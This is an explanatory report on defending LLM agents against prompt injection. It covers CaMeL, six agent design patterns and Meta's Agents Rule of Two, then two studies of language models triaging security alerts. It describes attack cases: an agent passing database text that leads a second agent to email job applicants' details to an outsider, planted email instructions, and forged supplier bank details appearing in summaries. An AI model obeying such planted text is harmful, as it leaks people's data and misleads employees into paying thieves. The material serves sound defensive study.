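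Agents that are each protected can still be unsafe together. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent put text from a database into its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their table worked the same way. After the researchers gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, none of the attacks succeeded. This change lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

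### What six design patterns forbid

CaMeL is an example of a broader approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. The researchers, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do.

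| Pattern | What it forbids | Work it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model sees no results from its actions and picks only from a fixed list | Summarising or answering mail | The model picks the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | Data cannot change the list of actions | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads | False content in an email that the plan sends |
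| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free text from several documents at once | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | Plans that depend on the meaning of that text | False values in permitted actions |
| Code, then execute | The agent follows a program written in advance | Steps that the program did not anticipate | False values in permitted actions |
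| Context minimisation | The model no longer sees the user's request when it writes the reply | Replies that depend on the request's exact wording | A bad first action based on the request |

CaMeL combines the dual model with a program written in advance, but it doesn't stop an instruction planted in one email from hiding another email. Map-reduce prevents this by having a separate model read each email and answer only whether it is urgent. The employee then gets a list of urgent messages but no free-form summary of the morning's mail.

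Unlike the others, context minimisation protects against the user's own request, which may be malicious or contain text copied from an attacker's website. CaMeL treats that request as trusted, so a planted instruction that an employee pastes into it can change the plan.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply because it doesn't require a special interpreter. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties:

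- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The company's email agent has all three, so under this rule it cannot answer strangers' mail unattended. The company could let it read only mail from trusted senders, take away its access to private data, or have an employee approve each message it sends. CaMeL can allow all three properties because it tracks each value separately, whereas Meta's rule restricts the whole session.

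Ariel Fogel warned in 2026 that attacks can work with only two of the three properties on a similar list, where the third was a way to send information out. Meta's third property is broader because it includes any change the agent can make, but the warning is still relevant. If the email agent could read strangers' mail and the customer records but could not send or change anything, a forged message about a supplier's new bank account could still appear in its summary, and the employee might then pay the thief.

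Meta accepts that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers a less serious outcome. It also accepts that users may approve warnings without reading them. The rule helps prevent the worst automated thefts, but an agent with two properties is not necessarily safe.

### Adoption by late 2026

It is unclear how many companies use these designs. In most of the 2026 work on CaMeL, researchers rerun or extend it, and none of the 15 agent programs in *OpenART Arena* was built like it. Anthropic's auto mode also checks actions outside the main model, but it uses trained detectors rather than fixed rules about where each value came from.

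OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, advises companies to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The design patterns have the same aim, but a company could follow this advice without separating instructions from data. A plausible reason for the patterns' slow adoption is that they prevent agents from doing some tasks. Customers notice immediately when an agent can't do its work, but they may never see the attack that a stricter design would have stopped.

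### The alert-triage study from Oslo

A redesigned system can also help when no attacker is trying to hijack the model. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, most of them false, so they have to decide which ones need attention, a task called triage. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested whether a structured investigation helps language models with triage.

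The experiment used an invented alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and two half-hours of logs from one web server. One half-hour covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other contained no attack. In the simple set-up, a model received the alert and an overview of the network log, such as the number of events and the most active addresses. It had to answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

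In the structured set-up, the model first chose searches from a menu, including a keyword search of the login records. Software ran the searches, and the model summarised the results in a separate call. In a third call, the model gave the verdict or requested one more round. Each model ran 100 times in each situation. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Model | Attack, simple | Attack, structured | No attack, simple | No attack, structured |
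|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Averaged over both periods and all four models, accuracy rose from 22% in the simple set-up to about 75% in the structured one. Gemma's perfect score in the simple set-up means little, because it answered "benign" every time. In the structured set-up, GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in every run that contained one but answered "uncertain" in every run that didn't, so an analyst would still have had to check all of those false alarms.

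The improvement can't be credited to structure alone, because the structured set-up also gave the models more information. In one run, the searches turned up 286 failed logins for a single account, which the overview did not show. In the simple set-up, the models most often answered "uncertain" to the attack, which was reasonable. The 100 runs also repeat the same two cases, so they show how consistent the models are but not how they would handle a different attack.

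### Whether a stronger model would close the gap

No model could have found those failed logins in the overview. In the simple set-up, the failure was structural until someone gave the model access to the login records. The Oslo study did not test whether a stronger model with that access would still need the prescribed steps.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of system design because it kept both the model and the access to evidence the same. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same search tools in six set-ups and tested it on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Five set-ups organised the work in common ways and missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The sixth, the researchers' own system, AIDA, missed 3.1%.

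In AIDA, one model call gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third makes the decision, applying a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than for passing it to an analyst. The ordinary set-ups often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30.3% when they found something.

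Much of AIDA's improvement over the ordinary set-ups may come from better instructions and a better record of the evidence. More computation doesn't explain the improvement, since one ordinary set-up used about as many tokens as AIDA and did worst of all. The debate between models doesn't explain most of it either. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA's evidence gatherer alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system, though with more false alarms. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, so the ordinary set-ups may also have suffered from poor elicitation.

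The choice of model still mattered a lot. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open models and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.10 and Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.95, although they are almost the same size. The far larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.72. A good structure does not make up for a model that can't carry out the steps, and size alone does not give a model that ability.

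Neither study tested a leading 2026 model in the ordinary set-up, so one of the four combinations of model and set-up is missing. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. A careful analyst with the same tools would not treat an empty search as proof of safety, so a stronger or better-trained model might well avoid that error too. Until someone runs that test, the triage failure is better described as a capability or training limit that a good system can work around than as a structural one.

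The two redesigns also conflict. Logs contain text that attackers can write, such as the web addresses they request, so a triage agent is open to prompt injection. Eilertsen and colleagues leave this problem to later work. CaMeL would set the agent's plan before it read any logs, but a good investigator chooses each search based on what the last one found. Under Meta's rule, the agent could search freely as long as it changed nothing. But closing an alert is a change, so a person would have to approve every dismissal, and dismissals are most of the work the company wanted to automate.
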